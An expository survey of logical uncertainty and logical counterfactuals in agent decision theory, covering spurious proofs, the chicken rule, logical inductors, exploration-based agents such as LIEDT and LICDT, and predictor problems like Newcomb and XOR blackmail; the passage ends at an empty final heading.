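# Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals: logical induction, exploration and asymptotic decision theory

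## Why an agent's unchosen actions are a logical problem, and what logical induction offers

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but a reasoner has not worked out, such as whether a large number is prime or what a slow program will print. A logical counterfactual says what would be true if a logical fact were different, for instance if a program returned a different output from the one it does return. Both arise in decision theory when an agent is a program that knows its own code. The agent compares its options by asking what would follow if its code returned each action, but the code returns only one of them, so the supposition is logically false for all the others.

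Much of the work on this question comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and from the online forums around it. MIRI's researchers wanted an exact account of what makes a decision good before anyone had to rely on artificial systems to make important decisions. From 2016 their main tool was the logical inductor, a computable method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

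### An agent that knows its own program

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons someone might not know what a computer will output. They may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss they can't see, and then only observation helps. Or they may know everything about the machine but not have done the calculation, for example if it computes the parity of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. They can resolve this second kind of uncertainty by thinking alone.

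Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of logical ignorance. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Coherence in this sense requires logical omniscience, a difficulty the statistician I. J. Good had noticed by 1950. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code also knows what it is about to do.

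The simplest case where this causes trouble is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses to introduce the subject. A deterministic program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it values only money. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to write down the calculation that leads it to do so. Suppose it does take the $10. Then "if I took the $5, I would get $5" has an antecedent that contradicts the program's own code. In classical logic a false antecedent implies everything, so "if I took the $5, I would get a million dollars" is just as true.

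Assigning probabilities to actions does not immediately solve the problem. Evidential decision theory, a standard theory of choice, values an action by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. But the probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is 0/0, and so undefined, when the agent has probability 0 of taking A. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raise this as the basic obstacle to the evidential approach in a deterministic world. They add that a little noise in the hardware would make the ratio defined but not sensible.

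Causal decision theory, the main rival, avoids the division. It represents the world as a graph of causes, removes the links between the agent's action and its causes, and sets the action directly. Soares and Fallenstein object that this also removes logical connections that should remain. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the other program cooperates with fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the causal calculation favours defection. But identical deterministic programs must produce the same output, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that one should instead vary the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. This is called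 a logical counterfactual, and they had no satisfactory definition of one.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

An agent could reason by proof instead of using probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant write the five-and-ten problem as two short programs, each with access to the other's code. The universe U() returns 10 if the agent A() returns 10, and 5 if A() returns 5. The agent searches for a long but fixed time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

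Given enough search time, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal theories such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. It states that if a theory can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then the theory can prove the sentence.

1. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
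2. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0 the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A() = 10 is false and a false statement implies anything.
4. The theory contains the code of both programs and can carry out steps 2 and 3 by itself. It therefore proves that a proof of P would make P true.
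5. By Löb's theorem the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though nothing in it is false. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that the $10 would be worth nothing, and that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking does not correct the mistake, because the agent makes it by thinking long enough to find the proof.

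The example is slightly rigged, as they admit, because the agent treats 10 as the default. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what each action yields, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the higher proven payoff. In this universe it takes the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs are also short and, unlike genuine ones, they barely get longer when the universe is harder to predict. If we replace U() with an equivalent but more convoluted program, the shortest proof will again be spurious.

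The remedy is to make the agent's behaviour refute any such proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that does this. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that Peano arithmetic proves would lead to the outcome being considered. Suppose it returned a policy only because arithmetic proved that it would not, which made the policy vacuously "imply" the best outcome. The procedure would then have done what arithmetic proved it would not do, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent.

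The chicken rule makes this an explicit first step. Before weighing its options, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the universe's code gives a very short proof that "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". Together with the spurious "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", this proves that A() is not 10. If the preliminary search runs a little longer than the main one, the agent would find that proof and take the $10, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So a consistent theory contains no spurious proof short enough for the agent to find.

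The rule protects the agent by preventing it from proving what it will choose, but it does not explain what it means to suppose, falsely, that a program returns a given output. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low". Their procedure may select "Medium" as the best policy for that program because of a vacuously true implication, since there is no self-reference to prevent this. The procedure also needs an oracle to determine which proofs exist, and it cannot handle outcomes that depend on chance. They thought it plausible that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, but wrote that no satisfactory one existed.

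### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a candidate two years later. Their setting has a list of theorems that grows each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. There is also a market that trades shares in sentences. One share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is between 0 and 1 and represents the probability of φ.

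A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares at these prices. Each day it takes the day's number and the price history as input and outputs its orders, and it must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader does not need information about which sentences are true. For example, one simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the other.

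A trader's holdings on day n have a net worth under each assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, so that it risks a finite sum for unlimited possible gain. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's risk stops growing on the day the theorem is listed, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also exploit the market using sentences that are never proved. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

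A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for any computable list of theorems. The criterion weakens the old "Dutch book" argument for probability theory, in which a rational agent accepts no set of bets that guarantees a loss. Under the weaker criterion, a reasoner fails only if a polynomial-time bookmaker could inflict unlimited losses on it.

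Their algorithm has a market maker and a single large trader. The large trader combines all the efficient traders, adding one each day. It gives each a set of fixed budgets, with weights that halve at each step down the list, so that if any one of them could exploit the market, the combination could too. The market maker receives the combined strategy before setting the day's prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. Because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a rational approximation by brute force, close enough that the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars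 on day n and less than $1 in all.

Continuity also keeps self-reference harmless. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would clear the market.

### A price that moves before the proof

Let prg be a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. Suppose the run on input n finishes only on day 2ⁿ, so the proof for input 40 arrives after about a trillion days. Yet once the inductor has learned the pattern, the price of the nth sentence is close to $1 by day n. If these prices kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and repeat, never holding more than one unsettled share.

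Logical induction's guarantees are about the long run. No computable function bounds the time an inductor needs to become confident of a given theorem, and an inductor can assign arbitrarily bad prices on any finite number of days and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. The guarantees therefore suit an agent that faces a sequence of similar decisions much better than one that must decide once.

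### What an agent can use

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could keep profiting forever from a price that never settled, by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0. The prg example illustrates a more general result. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, or to 0 if the sentences are refutable. Prices also reflect logical relations between sentences before anyone knows which are true. If exactly one of several sentences is true, as with "the agent takes the 5" and "the agent takes the 10", their prices come to sum to 1.

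Logical inductors are calibrated in a qualified sense. Suppose a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80 percent to infinitely many sentences in an efficiently generated sequence of decidable sentences. If the running share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 percent. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to about 80 percent.

An inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly between two bounds, the sentence stating this has a price near 1 on the same day. These beliefs are very precise but never exact. For sentences that are true exactly when their own price on day n is below 80 percent, the price converges to 80 percent, so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

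Utilities come in as logically uncertain variables: quantities, such as the output of a program, for which the theory proves that there is exactly one value. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is the average price of a ladder of sentences:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)]

These expectations converge, and they add up as ordinary expectations do.

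Conditional probability is the familiar ratio:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ)

Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ conditional on ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1, and set it to 1 when the price of ψ is zero. They prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. When ψ is refutable, this result places no constraint on the conditional prices, because adding ψ makes the theory contradictory. There is then no consistent truth assignment with which to value a trader's holdings, so any prices meet the logical induction criterion.

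"Logical Induction" (2016) collects marks of good reasoning from earlier literature, including the ability to answer "counterpossible" questions, which ask what would follow if a logically false statement were true. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician may say that non-modular elliptic curves would exist, but will not say that everything would follow. Some deterministic decision procedures depend on such questions about their own output, including what would follow from actions they do not choose. The paper calls it "interesting but unclear" whether logical inductors answer these questions well. It also says that a reasoner should be able to direct its effort to the claims on which a choice depends, and that logical inductors cannot do this because they do not decide which facts to reason about next. It does predict that they will replace the logically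 omniscient reasoners of game theory and economics in formal models.

The ratio nevertheless suggested a new way to define the value of an action. While an agent is still deliberating, its own output is an unfinished computation, so each possible action can have a price strictly between 0 and 1. The value of an action a can then be the expected utility given that action, Eₙ(U | A = a), with every price in the ladder replaced by a conditional one. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, "the agent takes the $10 and does not get $10" is refutable in every round, so its price goes to zero. Dividing by the price of "the agent takes the $10" leaves a conditional expectation close to $10, and the same calculation gives about $5 for the other bill. The agent takes the $10 without proving anything about itself, as long as neither of the prices it divides by goes to zero.

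## Conditioning on actions the agent almost never takes, and exploration as the repair

In April 2017 Scott Garrabrant published a counterexample in which one of those prices goes to zero and the agent takes the smaller bill forever. The usual repair is to make the agent try every action occasionally, which has its own drawbacks.

### A trader whose bad bets never come due

Garrabrant's agent faces the five-and-ten problem once per round. In round n it outputs Aₙ, which is 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so 5 is worth 0.5 and 10 is worth 1. It outputs 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and 10 otherwise. There is a logical inductor with which the agent settles on 5, even though 10 is worth more.

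The construction relies on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ when the conditional price is 30 cents, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.3 shares of ψ, which raises exactly what the purchase costs. If ψ is false, the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, it gains 70 cents when φ is true and loses 30 cents when φ is false.

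Suppose that one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. Every round it buys and sells conditional contracts until the value of the 5 is about 0.5 and the value of the 10 is about 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets on the 5 were accurate and its bets on the 10 lapse, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much, and they can't make money by betting that the 10 is worth 1, because those contracts lapse too.

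This is consistent with the guarantee that the price of "the agent takes the 10 and does not get its full value" goes to zero, because the price of "the agent takes the 10" also goes to zero. Suppose the second price is one in a million and nearly all of it comes from the case where the 10 pays nothing. Neither price is wrong by more than a millionth, but their ratio makes the 10 look worthless.

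Conditional estimates become unreliable well before the probability of the condition reaches zero. Appel's essay *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem on optimal polynomial-time estimators, by which the error in a conditional estimate grows as one over the probability of the condition. An error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.002 if the condition has probability 1/2, and by 0.1 if it has probability 1/100. At 1/1000, the error can cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

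One reader asked Garrabrant whether the market could fund some traders to keep the probability of every action above a minimum. The reply was that this would not make the wealthy trader lose money, because its contracts on the 10 are settled only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that. The same reader asked whether such a rich and perverse trader was a fair test. The reply was that it served as a worst case, which was needed because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, but that its relevance to real systems was a difficult question.

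Sam Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor escapes this example if it is modified so that its prices on each day respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly and it gives probability 1 to everything proved so far. The agent's utility function yields a very short proof that if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1. The price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" must then equal the price of "Aₙ = 10", so the conditional value of the 10 is 1 at any nonzero price, however small. But Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration. He expected that new ideas would be necessary for the problems logical inductors are meant for, where the agent cannot prove in time what each action yields and has to generalise from experience.

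### Acting on what seems unlikely

If the bets on the 10 are harmless to the trader only because the agent never takes the 10, an agent that sometimes takes it should put things right. Garrabrant's exploring agent fixes a small number ε and applies the first clause that fits:

1. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, output 5.
2. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, output 10.
3. If Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), output 5.
4. Otherwise, output 10.

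Epsilon-exploration means taking every action at some small minimum frequency, whatever its estimated value. Clauses 1 and 2 do this by a method called epsilon-chicken, in which the agent takes any action it assigns a probability below ε.

Suppose the wealthy trader has made the 5 look better. The agent takes the 5 under clause 3, except when the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below ε, in which case clause 2 makes it take the 10. Traders would profit by buying if the price stayed clearly below ε and by selling if it stayed clearly above, so the price settles close to ε. Because logical inductors are calibrated, the agent takes the 10 in about that share of rounds. The contracts on the 10 are then settled, and the wealthy trader loses money because it has been selling a claim that pays 1 for almost nothing. Its wealth is finite, so it can't do this indefinitely.

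In the long run the conditional values approach 0.5 and 1, so clause 4 makes the agent output 10, except in the roughly ε share of rounds when clause 1 makes it try the 5. Strictly, Garrabrant's result is that the lower density of rounds in which the agent outputs 5 is at most ε. The running share may fluctuate, but it keeps returning to ε or less.

### LIEDT and LICDT

Two standard agents separate the decision to explore from the choice of action. Both had been under discussion at MIRI since shortly after the invention of logical induction, and Abram Demski later compared them in detail. They use a sentence Sₙ that refers to its own price:

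Sₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε

The agent explores in round n exactly when Sₙ is true. It then takes the action it considers itself least likely to take when exploring. With k available actions, it therefore takes each one in at least about ε/k of all rounds.

Exploration here is deterministic. Sₙ is a fact of arithmetic that a computer can check by running the inductor through day n, but the inductor itself cannot predict it. As with the sentences that were true exactly when their own price was below 80 percent, the price stays too close to the threshold for any efficient trader to tell which side it will fall on. Exploration therefore looks like a random event of probability ε to the inductor and to any predictor with no more computing power.

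In the remaining rounds the two agents choose as follows:

- LIEDT, the logical-inductor version of evidential decision theory, takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a).
- LICDT, the causal version, takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ).

LICDT thus judges an action only by what happens when the agent takes it as an exploration step. This resembles a randomised trial, because choosing at random is supposed to remove the correlations that a deliberate choice may have with other things in the world, such as the choices of similar agents.

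LIEDT and LICDT differ less than their names suggest. If LIEDT settles on one action, it takes the others only when exploring, so it values them as LICDT does. The two agents can then disagree only about the value of the favoured action, and only if that action yields a different utility when taken as exploration. Demski proved that both agents converge to the same behaviour if utility depends only on the action, in the same way every round, and no two actions have the same utility. The inductor learns the actions' values through exploration, and once it ranks them correctly, the agent takes the best action except when exploring. Demski called the theorem "fairly boring" and had only conjectures for broader classes of problem.

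### From the chicken rule to exploration

Demski traces these agents back to the chicken rule for proof-based agents, under which an agent takes any action it proves it will not take. The probabilistic version has the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero. Every conditional expectation is then defined, but its denominator may still be tiny, which is all the wealthy trader needs. Raising the threshold from zero to ε gives epsilon-chicken. Applying the threshold to the probability of the separate sentence Sₙ, instead of the actions' probabilities, gives exploration that looks random to the agent.

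The chicken rule and exploration both keep the agent from becoming too sure that it will reject an action, so that it can still reason about taking it. The chicken rule blocks proofs that derive arbitrary consequences from an untaken action, and exploration keeps the agent from dividing by a probability close to zero when it conditions on an action.

But a proof-based agent that must take any action it proves it will not take never has to follow through if its theory is consistent, because it never finds such a proof. Demski compares this to learning from an experiment that one never performs. An explorer has to perform the experiment, because an inductor learns from patterns without waiting for a proof. If the agent never took the 10, the inductor's probability for "the agent takes the 10" would fall below ε, and the rule would then force the agent to take it. A calibrated probability can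 stay at ε only if the agent takes the action about an ε share of the time.

### Irreversible harm

Garrabrant saw at once that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Appel generalizes this into a case against exploration steps. If the world contains traps, meaning actions whose harm can never be undone, then an agent that explores forever is certain to fall into one. Appel's examples are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. A small ε gives little protection. If an agent has a one percent chance of exploring into a fatal action each round, its chance of surviving a thousand rounds is about one in 23,000.

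The problem doesn't appear in the usual logical-inductor setting, which scores each round separately. A loss in one round doesn't affect later rounds, so the model has no traps.

One reply to Appel is that an agent learns mostly from trials that happen outside its own lifetime. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 facing the same kind of choice, and see what happens when the smaller agent explores. Each agent then runs some risk of an irrecoverable step, but few of them will take one. This explains how exploration could help with a decision that an agent faces only once. Appel accepts the point about learning but says the agent must still explore just as much. The standard rule still requires infinitely many exploration steps, and the larger agent must take some of them.

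Appel would rather have the agent explore only for the value of information. It would try an unfamiliar action when it believes the action is not a trap and expects the knowledge gained to be worth more than the temporary loss. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones, already explores this way. Appel argues that such an agent would remove any additional exploration step from its own code because it expects to do better without one. A commenter doubted this, arguing that an agent that understands what exploration is for would keep it, and that in the proof-based case it is unclear how the agent could decide anything without the chicken rule.

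Exploring for information has a weakness similar to the wealthy trader problem. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that if AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed sequence of actions leads to hell, it will stick to that sequence forever and never find out whether the belief was true. Appel expects most false alarms of this kind to leave traces elsewhere. For example, one can learn about nuclear weapons from small tests in uninhabited places, and about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments at lower energies. Another commenter objected that some real traps may leave no such traces, and that what counts as a trap depends on how one divides up one's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and to hell otherwise, while B gives even odds. Viewed as a gamble, A is better. But if we describe the same choice as uncertainty between several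 deterministic worlds, it contains a trap that no amount of caution avoids. On this view, we can ask at most that an agent act well given its current beliefs.

Appel suggests deferring to a human early on, while the agent knows little. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent lets the human choose whenever it suspects a trap, learns from what the human does, and can eventually act better than the human. This works only if the human recognises the trap, so part of the problem is left to the human.

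### Testing whoever promises more

A later paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), keeps the trials but changes what triggers them. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. The agent chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent did not choose, so it needs no counterfactuals.

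The agent is measured against a set of hypotheses, for example all those computable within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. There must be a set of test rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, and the running total of reward minus promise over those tests must go to minus infinity, as measured in the rounds of rejection.

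In Garrabrant's problem, these conditions rule out an agent that takes the 5 forever. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the 10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent tests it, the reward equals the promise, so its record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10 in almost every round. The claim that the 10 is worthless, which caused the failure in the market, has no effect here. The agent has to test a hypothesis only if it promises more than the agent expects, and the test would show if that promise were false.

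Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to compute such an agent, using only slightly more time than the hypotheses themselves. In each round, the hypotheses bid in an auction to determine the agent's choice. Each bids the lower of the reward it promises and its current wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for instance 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over the rounds, so none is permanently excluded, but the total allowance per round goes to zero.

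Bad options thus get fewer and fewer trials, whereas epsilon-exploration tries them at a constant rate. The first hypothesis on the list receives about 14 units of allowance over a million rounds. If it loses half a unit on each test, it can be tested fewer than thirty times, compared with about 10,000 exploration steps for an agent with ε at one percent. Traps remain a danger, because the agent must still test a hypothesis that keeps predicting a high reward for a fatal action, and the theory evaluates each choice only by its immediate reward.

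Oesterheld and colleagues considered building their theory on logical inductors but rejected the idea because of Garrabrant's counterexample. Randomised actions would have fixed the problem, but they did not want a theory of rationality to require randomisation, partly because the usual standard for randomising agents, low regret, can favour bad behaviour. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. In one of their examples, an agent takes option a₁ with probability p, where a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2 and a₂ pays p/4 more than that. Always taking a₁ earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking a₂ earns 1/4 with no regret. They conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build agents that meet their criterion.

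### A model that includes the agent

Conditioning on one's own action returned in 2025 in work from Google that belongs to the tradition of AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that weighs hypotheses about whole "universes". Each universe predicts both what the agent will observe and what the agent will do. When the agent considers an action a after a history h, it updates the weight w of each universe λ as if it had already seen itself act:

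w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that universe λ assigns to action a, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over all universes. The agent then predicts the consequences of a with the new weights. This is evidential reasoning, and it has the familiar problem that ρ(a | h) may be zero.

Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give positive probability to every possible history and every next action, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it. In their most general construction, the agent's predictor is a weighted mixture of programs that can query the mixture's predictions. For every finite history, the mixture contains a program that prints it, so the denominator of the conditional probability is never zero.

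If an agent gives an action positive probability, its prediction conditional on that action is defined but may be inaccurate, as in Garrabrant's market. In the limit, the agent has learned its own deterministic policy and gives every other action probability zero, so predictions conditional on those actions are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them through a sequence of models that all have a grain of uncertainty and that approach the agent's final beliefs. The predictions depend on which sequence one picks, even when the sequences agree about everything that ever happens. Suppose two players both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the shrinking probability in the sequence lies on both of them defecting, a player concludes that if it defected, the other would too, so it cooperates. If the shrinking probability lies on that player defecting alone, it concludes that it could gain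 by defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that no observation ever contradicts and under which each agent's policy looks optimal to that agent. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never change it. They conclude that agents need robust exploration, and that exploring for the value of information is often too weak to overcome such convictions. They suggest looking at Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, but leave to future research how to adapt it for agents that model themselves.

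## Where exploration teaches the wrong counterfactuals

An exploring agent can take an action because it expects that action to have the best outcome, or because its exploration rule selected it. If the agent almost never takes the action by choice, its estimate of the action's value comes from exploration alone. This is harmless if the outcome depends only on the action. But Garrabrant pointed out, in the same post as the wealthy-trader counterexample, that the outcome may also depend on why the agent took the action. In particular, other agents may be able to predict a deliberate choice but not an exploratory one.

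### Predictors that cannot foresee exploration

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case of a predicted choice. A highly accurate predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars (two-boxing). One-boxers usually leave with the million. But the contents are fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory is usually said to recommend one-boxing, and causal decision theory two-boxing.

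In Garrabrant's version, the agent's own logical inductor is the predictor. The agent outputs 5 or 10 as before and explores by epsilon-chicken, but its utility is now:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

Taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds 0.005, while being expected to take the 5 adds up to 0.1.

Let p be Pₙ(Aₙ = 5). The inductor estimates its own prices very accurately, so the conditional value of taking the 5 approaches (5 + 100p)/1000 and the conditional value of taking the 10 approaches (10 + 100p)/1000. The same p appears in both because the inductor cannot predict whether the agent is about to explore. The value for the 10 is therefore higher by 0.005 whatever p is, and the agent settles on the 10.

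With ε at 0.01, p is then about 0.01, and the agent averages (9.95 + 1)/1000, or about 0.011. An agent that took the 5 in 99 percent of rounds would average (5.05 + 99)/1000, or about 0.104. If the exploring agent started out that way, it would still learn to switch to the 10, because each of its rare trials of the 10 would leave the prediction unchanged and yield 0.005 more than the 5.

Garrabrant describes the same process in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent's exploratory defections surprise the opponent and earn high payoffs, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then comes to expect defection, but the agent treats that change as independent of its own choice.

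Demski proved a matching theorem for LIEDT, the exploring agent that conditions on its actions. In his version, the agent receives 10 times the inductor's probability p that it will one-box, and loses 1 if it does. Two-boxing always looks better by 1, so LIEDT converges to two-boxing outside exploration rounds, although it is meant to be an evidential agent. He explains that the inductor's probabilities already account for the agent's general policy, so given p, the choice in a single round carries no further information about the prediction.

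The result reverses if the predictor is perfect. It then predicts exploratory choices too, so one-boxing always yields 9 and two-boxing always yields 0. LIEDT therefore one-boxes, and so does LICDT, its causal counterpart, which evaluates actions using only exploration rounds.

Ordinary learning algorithms have a similar limitation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that a value-based reinforcement learner, which learns to estimate each action's value, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In Garrabrant's problem, the policy of almost always taking the 5 is not ratifiable, because an agent known to follow it would gain by taking the 10.

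Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, which test whichever hypothesis predicts a higher reward, learn to one-box when the predictor is accurate, because one-boxing then reliably yields the large prize. Two such agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle on other outcomes. In Garrabrant's problem, however, the researchers' criterion does not lead the agent to take the 5. A hypothesis that can compute p may recommend the 10 and predict a reward of (10 + 100p)/1000. The reward always meets that prediction, so the agent must end up taking the 10 almost always, as in the original five-and-ten problem.

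### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In Garrabrant's problem, the agent and predictor have the same computing power, but in Agent Simulates Predictor the agent has much more. The agent faces Newcomb's problem and can run the predictor's entire calculation before choosing. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can still reason about what such an agent generally does. If the agent treats the calculated prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, a predictor that understands this leaves the opaque box empty. The agent would do better by reliably taking only the opaque box.

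LIEDT fails here for the same reason as before. Let q be the probability the weaker predictor assigns to the agent one-boxing. With the payoffs from Demski's theorem, one-boxing is worth 10q − 1 and two-boxing is worth 10q. The weaker predictor cannot foresee exploration, so q does not rise in the rounds where the agent one-boxes to explore. The agent therefore learns to two-box, and q falls towards the exploration rate. The agent ends up with a payoff near zero, whereas reliable one-boxing would have earned it nearly 9. Asymptotic decision theory was designed in part to get this problem right.

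### Blackmail by a perfect predictor

If a predictor does foresee exploration, the agent can make the opposite mistake and credit its action with effects it does not have. Demski shows this with XOR Blackmail. In about 1 percent of rounds, a disaster that the agent cannot predict costs it 2. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent may send a letter asking for a payment of 1. The researcher sends it only if either the disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

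Paying does not prevent the disaster. An agent that always pays receives a letter in the 99 percent of rounds without a disaster, and loses about 1.01 per round on average. An agent that never pays receives a letter only when the disaster has already happened, and loses about 0.02 per round on average.

LICDT pays when it receives a letter. When it explores after receiving one, paying coincides with no disaster and a loss of 1, while refusing coincides with the disaster and a loss of 2. LICDT therefore learns, accurately, that paying after a letter goes with smaller losses. Exploration cannot remove this correlation, as it was supposed to, because the researcher knows what the agent will do before deciding whether to write.

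Demski later noticed that agents using epsilon-chicken can refuse to pay after all, but only because they keep becoming too confident that they will pay. He called this an absolutely terrible reason. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the disaster strikes only once in 100,000 rounds. If the agent paid in at least 1 percent of all rounds, nearly every letter would arrive in a round where it was going to pay, so on receiving a letter it would be about 99.9 percent sure of paying. The probability of refusing would then be below ε, and epsilon-chicken would force the agent to refuse. The agent therefore cannot pay that often. In most rounds the researcher finds that it would refuse and sends nothing, which is the better outcome for the agent.

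The same mechanism hurts the agent in transparent Newcomb. There, the agent can see whether the large box is full, and the predictor fills it only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, it would become almost certain that it one-boxes on seeing one. Epsilon-chicken would then make it two-box. So the agent sees a full box only finitely many times, and the predictor leaves the box empty from then on.

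### Exploring early

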